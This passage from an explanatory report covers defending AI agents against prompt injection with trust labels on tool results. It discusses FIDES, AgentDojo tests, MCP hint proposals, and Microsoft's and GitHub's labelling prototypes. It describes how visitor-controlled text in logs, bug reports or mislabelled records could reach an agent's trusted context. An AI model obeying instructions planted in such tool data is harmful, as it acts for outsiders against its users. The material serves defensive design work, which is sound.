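FIDES can label each field separately, but only if the tool returns separate fields. Google's log records have named fields, so they would work. If a service returns a log entry as one block of text, the safe choice is to label the entire block untrusted. The planner then can't read the address either, and has to query the quarantined model for it.

Coarse labels can be as secure as precise ones. In the AgentDojo test by Xu and colleagues, the policy stopped every harmful call whether it treated all tool results as untrusted or only the planted ones. But coarse labels let the agent do less without approval. Microsoft's own example has this drawback because its tool puts an issue's title, body and author into one item with one label.

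A wrapper can sometimes separate the fields again, for example by splitting each line of an Apache log before the planner receives it. The wrapper has to handle quotation marks and line breaks correctly, or a visitor's text could end up in a trusted column. Error messages are harder to separate because they often mix the developer's words with a visitor's input in one sentence. The program that writes the log could store the two parts separately, but a company that only reads the log can't make that change.

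An agent's tools often come from different companies, so labels also need a common format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already lets a server describe its tools with hints, such as whether a tool deals with outside parties, but these hints don't indicate where a particular result came from. In March 2026, a post on the official MCP blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) listed five proposals for new hints, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity labels. That proposal, SEP-1913, was still a draft. It would allow labels on individual items in a mixed result, but the group responsible for hints had yet to decide whether hints belonged on results at all.

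The Model Context Protocol post also warns that a server can give false information about its tools, so software should not rely on hints from a server it doesn't trust. The warning matters less for a company's own log service than for a server from an unknown developer. Even a trustworthy server can label data poorly, for instance by marking a whole customer record as trusted because it came from the company's database.

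Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a working prototype that works without changing MCP. The prototype puts labels in a general metadata field that the protocol already provides, and each label can apply to the whole result or to one named field. A log server could therefore mark the User-Agent string as untrusted and the observed address as trusted. Software that doesn't understand the labels can ignore them.

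GitHub's MCP server can already send such labels, but only one for each whole result. It marks content from public projects as untrusted and content from private projects as trusted. Trusting a private project is risky if it contains customers' bug reports or copied log files. GitHub's command-line coding assistant, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for the labels, though its policies cover only some of the GitHub server's tools.

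For servers that send no labels, Microsoft offers a gateway that adds them. Someone has to specify the structure of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from the tool's inputs to its outputs, and choose or write a policy. That is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of tools. Microsoft suggests starting with the existing hints, for example by treating results from any tool that deals with outside parties as untrusted. With that default and a policy against running commands in an untrusted context, a coding agent that had read a Sentry report would need approval for every command, even if the report was genuine.
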